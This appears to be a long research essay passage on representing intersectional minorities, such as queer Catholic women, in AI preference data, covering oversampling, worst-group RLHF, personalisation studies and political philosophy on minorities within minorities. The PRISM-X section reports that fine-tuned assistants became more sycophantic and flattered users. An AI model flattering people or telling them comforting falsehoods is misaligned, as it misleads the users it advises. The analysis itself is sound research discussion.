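Weighting can also undo the benefit of oversampling. If the developer trains one reward model on the weighted comparisons, queer Catholics have 1% of the influence, as they would in a random sample. Without the weights, they have 25%, which overstates their share of the population. Oversampling therefore helps only if the developer analyses the intersection separately or trains a model that can respond to both attributes together.

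### Recruiting through community organisations

Commercial panels may not have 780 queer Catholic women, and some who are on a panel won't disclose their sexuality. A developer could instead work with organisations these women already trust, such as LGBTQ+ Catholic groups, support lines or sympathetic parishes. Their members could also suggest replies for raters to judge, which would help because Zhang and colleagues found that models seldom offer people the answer they want.

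The drawback is selection bias, because women who join an LGBTQ+ Catholic group have usually decided that they can be both queer and Catholic. Suppose 10% of queer Catholic women belong to such groups, and 90% of these members want B, compared with 60% of the others. The true figure is then 63%, but a survey of 780 members would give an estimate of 90%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Recruiting more members would narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, and no weighting could fix it, because the sample has no non-members to give more weight.

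A developer can check for this bias by adding a small sample from another source. A hundred queer Catholic women from a general panel would give a margin of error of about 10 points, enough to reveal a gap of nearly 30. The panel is biased too, because it misses women who conceal their sexuality, so agreement between the two samples would be reassuring but not conclusive. Researchers who study hidden populations also ask participants to recruit acquaintances, and give less weight to people with many contacts because they are easier to reach. This method reaches people who have never joined an organisation, but not those who know no other queer Catholics.

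### What each method can recover

The table ranks the methods by how much they can reveal about a small intersection whose preferences differ from its additive prediction.

| Method | What it can recover | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling with weights | The intersection's own answers, including interactions | The views of people who conceal their membership |
| Community recruitment | Views and possible replies that panels miss | How common those views are in the whole intersection |
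| Partial pooling | Steadier estimates for cells with dozens of people | A large interaction in a cell of five |
| Multicalibration | Errors in groups that nobody thought to check, given plenty of data | Errors in groups that are tiny or that the data can't identify |
| Post-stratification | Correct totals from a lopsided sample | What any cell wants |

Oversampling ranks first because it is the only method here that both collects new answers from the intersection and can show how common those answers are. Community recruitment ranks above the three modelling methods, even though its estimates may be biased, because modelling can't recover a view that nobody in the data expressed. The modelling methods are most useful after recruitment. With the variances assumed earlier, going from 5 queer Catholic women to 100 raises the weight on their own answers from 0.17 to 0.8. At the prices above,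 recruiting the other 95 would cost about £2,400, including screening.

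## Can training protect the worst-off group or the individual instead?

Even if a developer knows what queer religious women want, standard training would dilute their preferences. Some researchers therefore train for whichever group the model currently serves worst. Others ignore groups and train on each person's own choices.

### Training for the group that fares worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a proof that a single reward model can't serve people who disagree. If a group makes up a share η of the raters, its loss from sharing a reward model with everyone else is at least

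constant × ε × (1 − η)

Here ε is how much further the group's choices are from a comparison group's than any other group's are. More data doesn't remove this loss. But the result applies only when ε is positive, so it may not cover a group whose preferences fall between those of two others, as the queer religious women's roughly do in the wedding example.

Their remedy comes from a rule in social choice theory, which says that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. It works in five steps:

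1. The developer decides how many groups to look for and gives each one its own reward model.
2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model makes her choices most probable. If one model gives her three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, she joins the first group, because 0.336 is more than 0.024.
3. The developer refits each reward model to its own members' choices, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
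4. The developer scores the assistant's current replies with every reward model and finds the group with the lowest average.
5. A round of training raises that group's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat, and a different group may come last next time.

To show the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups and varied their sizes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then compared assistants on three pairs of simulated groups. The table gives the average share of comparisons in which each assistant beat the model it started from.

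| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group rule | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The rule helped the second group without hurting the first. But the researchers seem to have learned the groups from 60 simulated users split evenly in two, so the fairest comparison is probably with the middle row, where the gains are only 1.4 and 4.3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, and the language model GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results.

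### The rule in the wedding example

In the earlier example, a woman asks whether to bring her girlfriend to a church wedding. Reply A tells her to go alone, B takes both her faith and her relationship seriously, and C treats her religion as the problem. In the next table, a group's score for a reply is the share of the group that chooses it.

| Reply | Religious women | Queer women | Average | Lower score |
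|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.75% | 2.4% | 37% | 2.4% |
| B | 23% | 21.1% | 22% | 21.1% |
| C | 5.25% | 76.5% | 41% | 5.25% |

Averaging picks C. The worst-group rule picks B, because B's lower group score, 21.1%, is higher than the lower group score of either A or C. Since 80% of the religious queer women want B, the rule serves them well even though it doesn't consider them as a separate group.

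This result depends on the assistant giving everyone the same reply. A language model can vary its replies, and if it gave A half the time and C half the time, it would score about 39% with each group. That is higher than 21.1%, so the rule would select this mix, and the religious queer women would get a reply they want only 10% of the time.

The scale of the scores matters too. Under the reward formula given earlier, a score rises with the logarithm of the share, which makes very unpopular replies much more costly. On that scale, the rule would give B about 97% of the time. (Both calculations leave out the penalty for drifting from the original model.)

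The formula also uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change its predictions, but that group might then never count as the worst off. The raters' choices can't determine how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, so the developer has to decide.

### A reply that neither group wants

Religious queer women did well in that example because they wanted the compromise between the two larger groups. Suppose another reply, D, suggests that she attend the ceremony alone and bring her girlfriend to the party afterwards. Nearly all religious queer women choose it, and hardly anybody else does.

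| Women | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and straight (950) | 70% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Religious and queer (50) | 2% | 4% | 4% | 90% |
| Secular and queer (950) | 2% | 18% | 74% | 6% |
| All religious women | 66.6% | 19.2% | 4% | 10.2% |
| All queer women | 2% | 17.3% | 70.5% | 10.2% |
| Lowest score, two groups | 2% | 17.3% | 4% | 10.2% |
| Lowest score, with the 50 as a third group | 2% | 4% | 4% | 10.2% |

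When applied to only the two larger groups, the rule still picks B, which 4% of the religious queer women want. Letting the assistant vary its replies would not help them. *MPO* (2025), a paper on another way to combine preferences, shows that the worst-group rule is equivalent to averaging the groups' scores with the weights that make the average lowest. Both groups score B above D, so no weighting of those two groups can put D first.

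If the developer names the 50 women as a third group, the rule selects D. But then all 1,950 women get a reply that only 8% of them want, because the rule gives 50 people as much protection as 950. That is hard to justify when the other women would be content with a different reply. Once the developer can recognise the 50 women, it makes more sense to give them D and leave everyone else's reply unchanged.

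Chakraborty and colleagues' method groups people by their choices, so it could in principle find the 50 women without asking anyone about her sexuality, which would help with women who conceal it. But if a developer looks for only two groups, the method will put each of the 50 women in whichever one fits her other choices better. The developer would have to suspect that a third group exists before looking for it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method only with two groups, and it sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds.

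### Very small minorities

Each reward model learns only from its own group, so a small group's model is unreliable. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. When they varied the minority's share, the rule came close to treating the two groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%, and few intersectional groups are anywhere near that large.

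Their alternative learns a set of traits from everyone's choices and estimates only how much each group cares about each trait, so a small group needs far less data of its own. They tested this on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows how well the assistant satisfied the minority.

| Minority's share | Reviews, worst-group rule | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, worst-group rule | Maths, shared traits |
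|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics problems, it did worse than the original rule at minority shares of 15% and 20%. Some of the variation in the table is probably chance, since the original rule served a 1% minority better than a 5% one on mathematics.

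Mukherjee and colleagues also designed the two groups to share some preferences, for short reviews and correct answers. Like partial pooling, the method works for small groups that resemble larger ones. In the wedding example, if the traits came only from religious women's and queer women's preferences, sharing them could lead to B but never to D. To reach D, the method would have to learn a new trait from the 50 women's own choices, and there may be too few of those to do so reliably.

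The study simulated its groups, and each person belonged to exactly one. Applying its method to real people would mean deciding whether a queer religious woman counts as queer, as religious, or as a group of her own.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

A simpler idea is to keep every rater's judgement instead of settling disagreements before training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* tested this with the 1,095 American and German participants described earlier. Each rated five responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement, and measured how much less toxic each model's replies became.

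| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. The researchers conclude that majority voting suppresses minority views and that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support the claim about toxicity better than the one about minority views. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. Another language model scored the finished models' toxicity on a single scale, which can't show whether the outvoted raters liked the new replies better.

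In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those tuned on men's, on a 100-point scale. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. These differences are small, and people within each group disagreed a great deal, with agreement about toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 1 would be perfect.

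Neither this experiment nor the analysis of the ratings tested a combination of attributes. If ethnicity, politics and gender were unrelated, the sample would include about 13 conservative Black women, who would have supplied 65 of the 5,475 toxicity ratings. The published breakdown of participants doesn't include religion or sexual orientation.

### Learning from each person

A developer can avoid choosing groups by learning from each user. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this on real people by inviting back participants from the PRISM dataset. Two years after rating responses for PRISM, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

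- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the same one after fine-tuning on all of PRISM's ratings together.
- The personal model was also fine-tuned on PRISM, but with a separate learned code for each participant.
- The prompted model had no extra training. It received a written description of the participant, which for some people gave only demographics and for others added a summary of their past preferences.

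The personal code consists of ten "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that take the place of words at the start of a conversation. The model builds each person's code by mixing a shared set of components, and training adjusts both the components and each person's mixture. Data from one person can therefore improve the codes of others without assigning anyone to a demographic group.

Participants had a conversation with every model on each of four topics: anything they liked, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

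| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating compared with generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on many people's ratings. Adding a personal code gained another 1.5 points on the rating scale. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the personal model's lead over the pooled one was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap a good deal and that the pooled model may already adapt to different people through the topics they raise.

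The small average gain is weak evidence about intersections, because averaging dilutes large gains in small groups here too. If 1% of participants gained 30 points from the personal code and nobody else gained, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. An average gain of 1.5 points could reflect a large benefit for a few people whom the pooled model serves badly, or a small benefit for most people. Comparing the gains of participants whose ratings were furthest from the average with everyone else's would help distinguish these possibilities.

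Participants preferred the fine-tuned models partly because their replies were longer. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply raised the odds that a participant would choose it by 57%. After the researchers controlled for length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more than the personal model's.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), and participants rewarded this. An assistant trained only on a queer Catholic woman's immediate approval might learn to tell her that the wedding will go smoothly, whatever the parish is like.

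### Simulated users

Developers often test personalisation on language models that simulate users, and the tests of worst-group training above also relied on simulated preferences. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, given the person's demographics and their own description of their values.

The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order overall as the real ones, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. GPT-4o's favourite matched the real participant's 32% of the time when it held its own conversations and 40% when it read the participant's conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Even participants' own ratings agreed with their own rankings only 69% of the time.

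The simulated users also tended to prefer whichever model came first in their instructions, and their conversations were far more alike than real people's. They leaned towards general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real participants raised subjects such as abortion and British immigration. A developer could use a simulation like this to find out which model is more popular overall, but it is a poor test of whether a method helps people with unusual needs.

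### Profiles of stated values

Personal codes are numbers that nobody can read or correct. The alternative is a value profile, a short text describing what someone cares about. The woman in the wedding example might write that her faith and her relationship both matter, and that she wants practical help instead of a verdict on either. This gives the assistant most of what it needs without a demographic label or data from other women like her.

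A profile of someone's preferences needn't go out of date quickly. Two years after PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave, 92% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made some edits.

The evidence that profiles improve an assistant's replies is weaker. In PRISM-X, participants rated the prompted model 59 on average when it had a summary of their past preferences, and 52 when it had only their demographics. The personal model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59. The summary therefore did about as well as telling the model nothing about the participant, and demographics alone did worse.

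This test did not isolate the effect of value profiles, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries, partly from past conversations, and the prompt still included the demographics. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal. The prompted models also wrote the shortest replies, which accounts for much of their low standing. More capable models may use a profile better than the small open models in the study.

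### What personalisation costs

Personalisation needs data from every user. PRISM participants who talked to models gave about 49 ratings each, and most ordinary users would probably give far fewer. The ratings also have to cover the subject in question. A woman's ratings of answers about recipes and tax returns may show that she likes short replies, but they give little evidence of what she wants to hear about a church wedding.

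The system also has to recognise the same person each time and keep a record of her preferences. A woman who has never told anyone that she is queer might reveal it through her ratings, and a personal code could store that information in a form she can't inspect. A written profile lets her see and delete what the system holds, but anyone else who opens her account can read it.

PRISM-X participants rated methods for learning a user's preferences on how useful and comfortable they seemed and how much control they left to the user. Methods that ask people directly, such as having them rate replies or state preferences, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. People with something to hide may prefer being asked directly more strongly than the average participant does.

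Some tasks have no individual to learn from. An institution that asks a model what Catholics think needs a description of a population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that accurate predictions for individuals don't show that a system represents disagreement in the population. A developer also has to choose default behaviour for users who haven't personalised the model.

New users are the hardest case for individual learning, because the system has no data on their preferences. In PRISM-X, the personal model was designed to give an unfamiliar user a generic code, which reflects preferences common to everyone in the training data. Someone with unusual preferences therefore starts with a model based on the averages that personalisation was supposed to replace.

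How long this lasts depends on how quickly the system increases the weight on a person's own ratings. If it weights them as partial pooling did in the earlier example, they count for half after 25 ratings. At that point, replies would be about 5 points off for a user whose preferences were 10 points from the average, but 30 points off for a user 60 points from it. The second user might stop using the assistant before it had learned much about her, and then the people it served worst would also give it the least data.

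A better starting point would shorten this period. If the woman mentions her girlfriend and her parish in her first message, the assistant could start from what other queer religious women wanted and adjust as she responds. This requires the developer to have asked enough queer religious women what they want.

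## Which intersections should be represented, and who decides?

Asking queer religious women what they want takes time and money, and they are one of many intersectional groups. A developer who agrees to consult them has no obvious reason to refuse disabled immigrants, widowed Muslims or gay farmers, but can't consult everyone. To choose among these groups, the developer needs some view of what it owes to people at an intersection.

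The moral argument has three premises: people at an intersection hold values that their separate groups don't predict, aggregating by group drops those values, and dropping them wrongs the people who hold them. Averages do drop the values of small intersections, but the evidence that those values are distinct is limited. The third premise is a moral claim, and how much it depends on the other two varies with the kind of wrong.

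### What kind of wrong it is

The simplest answer is that the woman who asks about the wedding gets worse service, because the advice suits other people. This complaint holds even if the effects of being queer and being religious simply add up, since a group average still serves her badly. But on this account she has no stronger claim than a left-handed accountant whose tastes are equally unusual and who gets equally poor answers. The developer could also fix this without any data on queer Catholics, by having the assistant ask what she wants before it advises her.

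Another answer is unequal standing. Suppose a town council consults every neighbourhood except one, and the residents of that one agree with everybody else. Consulting them wouldn't have changed the council's decision, but they still have a complaint. Queer religious people have the same complaint if a developer's consultation leaves them out, even if their preferences match the additive prediction exactly. Their complaint is stronger because other institutions have long treated them as if they don't exist.

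Unlike a council, a company has no duty to consult the public about the design of an ordinary product. This argument applies to most of what an AI assistant does. It is weaker when a large part of the public takes family problems to the same assistant, and it fails when an institution that owed the public a hearing uses a model's answers instead.

The remaining answer is that the system is presented as speaking for her. When it is used to advise her on what a Catholic should do, or to inform an institution of what Catholics think, it gives the views of other Catholics. Political philosophers have argued for decades about this wrong in cases that don't involve computers.

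### Minorities within minorities

In the 1990s, political theorists debated whether cultural minorities should have rights as groups. *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998) lists claims such groups made, including guaranteed political representation, public money for their schools and exemptions from general laws. Liberal defenders of group rights argued that individuals need a secure culture of their own to develop self-respect and to choose how to live. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, objected that this defence ignores the different positions a culture assigns to its members.

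Okin's main example is Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal's defence of state support for Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. They argued that each member has an overriding interest in preserving "his personality identity", meaning his way of life and the traits central to it. Okin replies that the central trait in that community is being a scholar of the Torah, which only men can be. Girls are brought up to support the scholars and raise their children. So the identity the two philosophers attribute to the group is that of its men.

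Okin's 1999 book *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a real tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. She claims that a group's more powerful members, usually men, are in a position to "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests" (quoted in Philosophie InDebate's *Should Cultural Groups Receive Group Rights?*, 2014). Bhikhu Parekh wrote in a reply to her that she wanted to stop self-proclaimed leaders from being a minority's only spokesmen. In a 1998 article, Okin asks for women to be fully represented in any negotiation over group rights. She specifically includes young women, an intersection of age and sex, because older women often help to enforce the group's rules.

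In *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, Leslie Green (1994) argues more generally that a group that asks the majority to respect it as a minority must respect the minorities inside it.

Okin's point applies to some AI systems more than others. The dominant members of a religion shape how a model represents it mainly through text, because clergy and officials write far more about doctrine than ordinary members do. That may be one reason why the simulated respondents of Yao and colleagues came closer to the views people thought their community expected than to the views those people actually held. Clergy have no such advantage in a preference dataset, so an average over Catholic raters reflects the views of the majority, which may differ from their bishop's.

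Queer members of a religion also differ from the women Okin discusses. A conservative congregation has a role for women, though Okin thinks it a bad one, but it may not accept a woman with a girlfriend. Consulting "Catholic women" might therefore fully answer Okin's objection and still leave out the woman in the wedding example.

### Replies from defenders of group autonomy

Okin's critics accept that groups contain inequality but dispute what outsiders may do about it. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, argues that she fails to distinguish oppressed groups from others. He thinks the Israeli state could reasonably reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish marriages. But if it reformed Muslim family law, a mostly Jewish legislature would be imposing change on a community the state oppresses, which he considers an injustice too.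 He thinks avoiding this injustice is often more important than avoiding discrimination against women. For Muslims in India and Israel, he would have the state encourage the community to make its own reforms, and would have the state do more to empower all women in the country.

Adding dissenting Muslims to a dataset doesn't force any community to do anything, so most of this objection fails. It has some force when a developer overweights dissenters to make a religion sound more liberal than its members are. A foreign company would then be deciding what Islam teaches, and Muslims who found out would have good reason to distrust whatever the assistant told them about their faith.

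Spinner-Halev also reads some of Okin's evidence differently. Okin cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant girls at a California high school, who faced far more pressure than their brothers to keep up their parents' culture. In a passage Okin leaves out, nearly all of these girls expected to be more lenient with their own daughters. Spinner-Halev takes this as proof of how fast a liberal society changes immigrant families. For a developer, this means that an average over such a community describes one moment in a rapid change, and the young women whose views it dilutes may be the best guide to what the community will think in 20 years.

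Other critics objected to how Okin portrayed the women themselves. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, as Philosophie InDebate reports, called the portrayal paternalistic towards women who have rich religious lives and don't need Western feminists to rescue them. Homi Bhabha objected that liberals often imagine minorities as the abject subjects of unchanging traditions, which is also how the patriarchal elders of those communities like to present them. A model could easily make this mistake. If it has learned that religion oppresses queer people, it will treat a queer Catholic's faith as an injury, as reply C does in the wedding example by treating her religion as the problem.

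Janet Halley saw the dispute between Okin and Will Kymlicka, a defender of group rights, as mostly factual. Both would criticise a group that restricts its members' liberty, but they disagree about how often and how badly women's rights conflict with group rights. Similarly, people who accept all the moral claims about intersections in AI could still disagree about whether distinct values at intersections are common enough to be worth a developer's money to represent.

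*Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (Zucker, 2022) contains the proposal that helps most with the wedding. Miriam Zucker objects that the literature offers vulnerable members only state intervention to liberate them or the right to leave, which in practice means submitting or giving up family, friends and sometimes custody of their children. She proposes "gradational exit", in which a person can withdraw from one practice or one part of community life and keep the rest. The woman submits in Reply A and leaves in Reply C, the two outcomes Zucker objects to, while Reply B is a gradational exit.

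Zucker also argues that the state helped cause the problem. In Canada, an 1869 law took Indian status away from Indigenous women who married men without it. The government imposed this rule, which was not an old Indigenous tradition, along with band councils that only men elected. It repealed the marriage rule only in 1985. She concludes that a state should start by undoing its own contribution to the problem. The same reasoning applies to a developer, who chose the labels, the raters and the candidate replies and can fix them without having an opinion about the Catholic Church.

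### Whether the subdividing ever stops

If queer Catholic women have a claim to representation, then so may young queer Catholic women, and young queer Catholic women with children. Each added attribute makes the groups smaller, until only individuals remain. Just 33 yes-or-no attributes, each splitting people evenly and independently, would give everyone on earth a separate cell. The survey sample needed also grows quickly. Two attributes with five values each make 25 cells, so a survey with 100 people in each cell needs 2,500 people. Four such attributes need 62,500 people, and ten need almost a billion. The philosopher Youjin Kong described the problem as a dilemma in 2022. Anyone applying a fairness standard to subgroups must either keep splitting them or pick some arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice allows the gerrymandering that the standard was supposed to prevent.

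This regress into ever smaller groups can't justify going back to groups defined by one attribute. If stopping at queer Catholic women is arbitrary, so is stopping at Catholics, and the only non-arbitrary units left are humanity as a whole and the individual.

Statistics provides one stopping rule that isn't arbitrary. Suppose *n* people from a group answer a question, and the developer wonders whether to split them into two equal halves whose true averages differ by *d*. Leaving them together gives each half an estimate that is wrong by *d*/2. Splitting them removes that error but doubles the variance, because each estimate now rests on half the people. With σ² as the variance of one person's answer, splitting is better when

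*d*²/4 > σ²/*n*

For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, this means *d* must be more than 1/√*n*.

| People in the group | Smallest difference worth splitting for |
|---|---|
| 36 | 17 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 517 | 4 points |
| 2,500 | 2 points |

The Singapore survey had 36 Indian Muslims and 517 Chinese Buddhists. By this rule, a developer should treat Chinese Buddhist men and women separately if they differ by 5 points, but should combine Indian Muslim men and women even if they differ by 15. The rule is correct about estimation, but it gives the largest groups the finest detail. A developer can use it to decide how finely to divide the existing data, but not whom to recruit next.

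Some people would count only the intersections tied to social power. Spinner-Halev's definition of an oppressed group could serve as the test. Under his definition, a group is oppressed if others violate its members' basic rights, if their economic opportunities are severely reduced, or if public and economic institutions discriminate against them considerably. The discrimination must come from their membership and seem unlikely to end without the state's help. This test would include gay people in a country that imprisons them, but not left-handed accountants. If a developer recognised eight such dimensions, with two positions on each, there would be 256 intersections, and including 100 people from each would require a large but finite survey of 25,600 people.

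However, the test measures disadvantage, which is an unreliable sign of distinct opinions. People also disagree about which groups pass it, and the answer varies by country, as with caste. *The Distinctive Political Status of Dissident Minorities* (Schraub, 2020) describes members of marginalized groups who dissent from their group's consensus on matters that others see as critical to its liberation. The test overlooks these people too. They may share every recorded attribute with the people they disagree with, so a cross-table could not separate them.

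Another answer is to count only the intersections that matter to the question. Sexuality and religion both bear on the wedding, but neither bears on converting a recipe to metric units. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) make a version of this argument about culture, which they compare to a fractal because it stays complex however closely one looks. They point out that social scientists cope by restricting each study to a particular context, and that developers could do the same. But a developer often can't tell which attributes matter until after asking people. A cheap pilot study can reduce this problem if someone thinks to run one.

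One could also follow the regress to its end and treat the individual as the unit. *Feminism and Multiculturalism* limits itself to arguments on which groups matter only because they matter to their members. *Social groups and normative individualism* mentions the related worry that treating groups as holders of rights and sufferers of injustice lumps very different people together. If the individual is the unit, intersections are only a tool for guessing what someone wants before she tells us. But one person's case can't show a pattern. If a woman gets bad advice, no one can tell whether she was unlucky or the system is at fault without comparing many women like her.

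These replies conflict less than they seem to, because each addresses a different wrong. If the wrong is that some people get worse service, the individual is the right unit, and intersections help only until the assistant knows the person better. If the wrong is unequal standing, power should decide which intersections count, because the complaint rests on a history of exclusion. If the wrong is speaking for other people, the regress into ever smaller groups hardly arises, because a system that reports what Catholics think can say how divided they are, and that some are both queer and devout, without estimating the views of every subgroup.

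### Categories and structures

Researchers on intersectionality disagree about whether to use demographic categories at all. In 2005 the sociologist Leslie McCall sorted their work into three approaches, which suggest quite different projects for an AI developer.

| Approach | Attitude to categories | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticategorical | Labels such as "woman" simplify lives too much to be trusted | Drop the labels and work from what each user says |
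| Intracategorical | Labels are useful for finding a neglected group, whose variety then needs close study | Interview queer Catholic women at length and let them write replies |
| Intercategorical | Existing labels are imperfect but can be used provisionally to compare many groups | Recruit people from every combination and compare their answers |

McCall's research on wage inequality took the intercategorical approach, as do nearly all studies of preference data, including DIVE with its 30 cells. Of McCall's three approaches, it is the only one that can measure an interaction effect. But researchers can't use it to discover answers they didn't think to offer as options, and long interviews are better for finding those.

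Orlowski and colleagues want more of that kind of work. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid but have different meanings. They argue that a model that scores 90% on questions about a culture may still miss such differences, so developers should also evaluate models by ethnographic methods, such as watching how people use them in real situations. They conclude that cultural alignment can only be a property of single interactions, not of a model. That seems too strong, because a developer has to choose one model to release and needs some evidence about how it will usually behave. But cross-tables don't record that bringing a girlfriend to a church wedding can be a protest in one parish and unremarkable in another.

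A more radical criticism is that cross-tabulation misses the point of intersectionality. In 2023, Anaelia Ovalle and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that most reduced intersectionality to fairness metrics for demographic subgroups, with little attention to power or social context. Kong argued that such work studies the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, when intersectionality is about the intersection of oppressions, such as racism and sexism. Equal error rates for every subgroup would not address who built the system or what it is for. In the wedding example, a developer could recruit 100 queer Catholic women to fill the empty cell and then call the model intersectional, although the women would have rated replies that other people wrote to questions that other people chose.

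I find the criticism right about sufficiency and unpersuasive as a reason to stop counting.

Crenshaw's example depends on a cross-table, because General Motors' hiring looked acceptable until somebody counted workers by race and sex together. Involving the affected people in designing the system is the usual alternative to counting, but someone must decide which people to invite, so it faces the same regress into ever smaller groups. Kong's objection to equal outcomes applies only in part, since a pluralistic assistant is supposed to give people different answers. The practical demand that people at an intersection help choose the questions and write the replies still stands.

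### Being counted and being safe

Dividing groups into ever narrower intersections, the regress that troubles philosophers, also erodes people's anonymity. In a town of 20,000 adults where 0.5% are queer Catholic women, that group has 100 members. Adding a five-year age band to a record narrows the group to about eight. If the record also gives an occupation that 3% of them share, it probably fits only one woman. The attributes that help represent her preferences also make her easier to identify. Her parish or family could do so with far less information than a stranger would need.

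Removing names therefore protects her very little. Another protection, differential privacy, adds random noise to published counts so that a reader can't tell whether any one person is in the data. At a common setting, the noise typically changes a count by about 1.4 people. That makes little difference to a count of 500 but is more than a quarter of a count of five, so the groups that most need protection lose the most accuracy. Stronger settings add more noise, which can hide a small group's answers entirely.

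European data protection law recognises part of the danger by treating religious belief and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which an organisation generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific justification. But consent covers only the people a developer asks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that many people whose online writing is used to train models don't know it. A woman who wrote about her girlfriend on a Catholic forum under a false name may be among them.

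Counting can also endanger people whom nobody has identified. If a published dataset showed that a small congregation had several queer members, other members might start looking for them.

These risks come from keeping the record, while the benefit comes mostly from the reply, so a developer can sometimes separate the two. Once a few hundred consenting volunteers have shown that reply B is popular, the assistant can offer it to anyone who mentions a partner and a parish, without storing a label for that person. The developer could recruit volunteers from countries where disclosure is fairly safe, but if it heard only from them, the assistant might never suggest going alone, which may well be the best advice for some women in more dangerous places.

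### What group averages have in their favour

The most obvious advantage of group averages is their low cost. Good surveys already exist for countries and large religions. For most intersections, a developer would have to pay for new data. With a fixed budget, it might do more good by surveying a country that no dataset covers.

It is also easier to hold a developer accountable for averages, because anybody can compare a model's account of Catholic opinion with a published survey of Catholics. Intersections give the developer far more discretion. Ten attributes with five values each form 1,125 pairs of traits, and if a developer tested every pair at the usual 5% level, about 56 would look distinctive by chance alone. A developer who wanted to look inclusive could report a handful of flattering pairs, and outsiders couldn't easily tell what the rest showed. A fixed list of broad groups, announced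 in advance, is harder to manipulate, though it is cruder.

Defenders of averages also argue that developers should respect how a group defines itself. Catholics or Muslims may reasonably object when a company divides them into categories they don't use. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because an average isn't the group's own definition either. Churches, for example, don't set doctrine by averaging their members' survey answers. A developer who wanted to respect a group's collective decisions would turn to its institutions, which would raise Okin's complaint about who controls them.

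The institutions may not even be the group's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a Pueblo rule that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group as an example of what a group right may protect. The Canadian rule against women who married out looked similar, but the government wrote it. The same government also designed the band councils that anyone at the time would have consulted about what their communities wanted.

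### Who decides

Members of a group disagree among themselves about its rules, its practices and who speaks for it. Monique Deveaux's *Gender and Justice* mentions disputes over membership rules in Native American communities and over arranged marriage among South Asian immigrants, and describes group identities as strategic and contested. Developers therefore can't count on a group ever settling who speaks for it.

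Leaving reform to the group has limits too. Zucker cites Gurpreet Mahajan's observation that reform from within has worked in India only where it met the least resistance. Among the Parsis, a few liberal men made the community's family laws fairer to women, but no women took part, so the good outcome depended on the men's goodwill.

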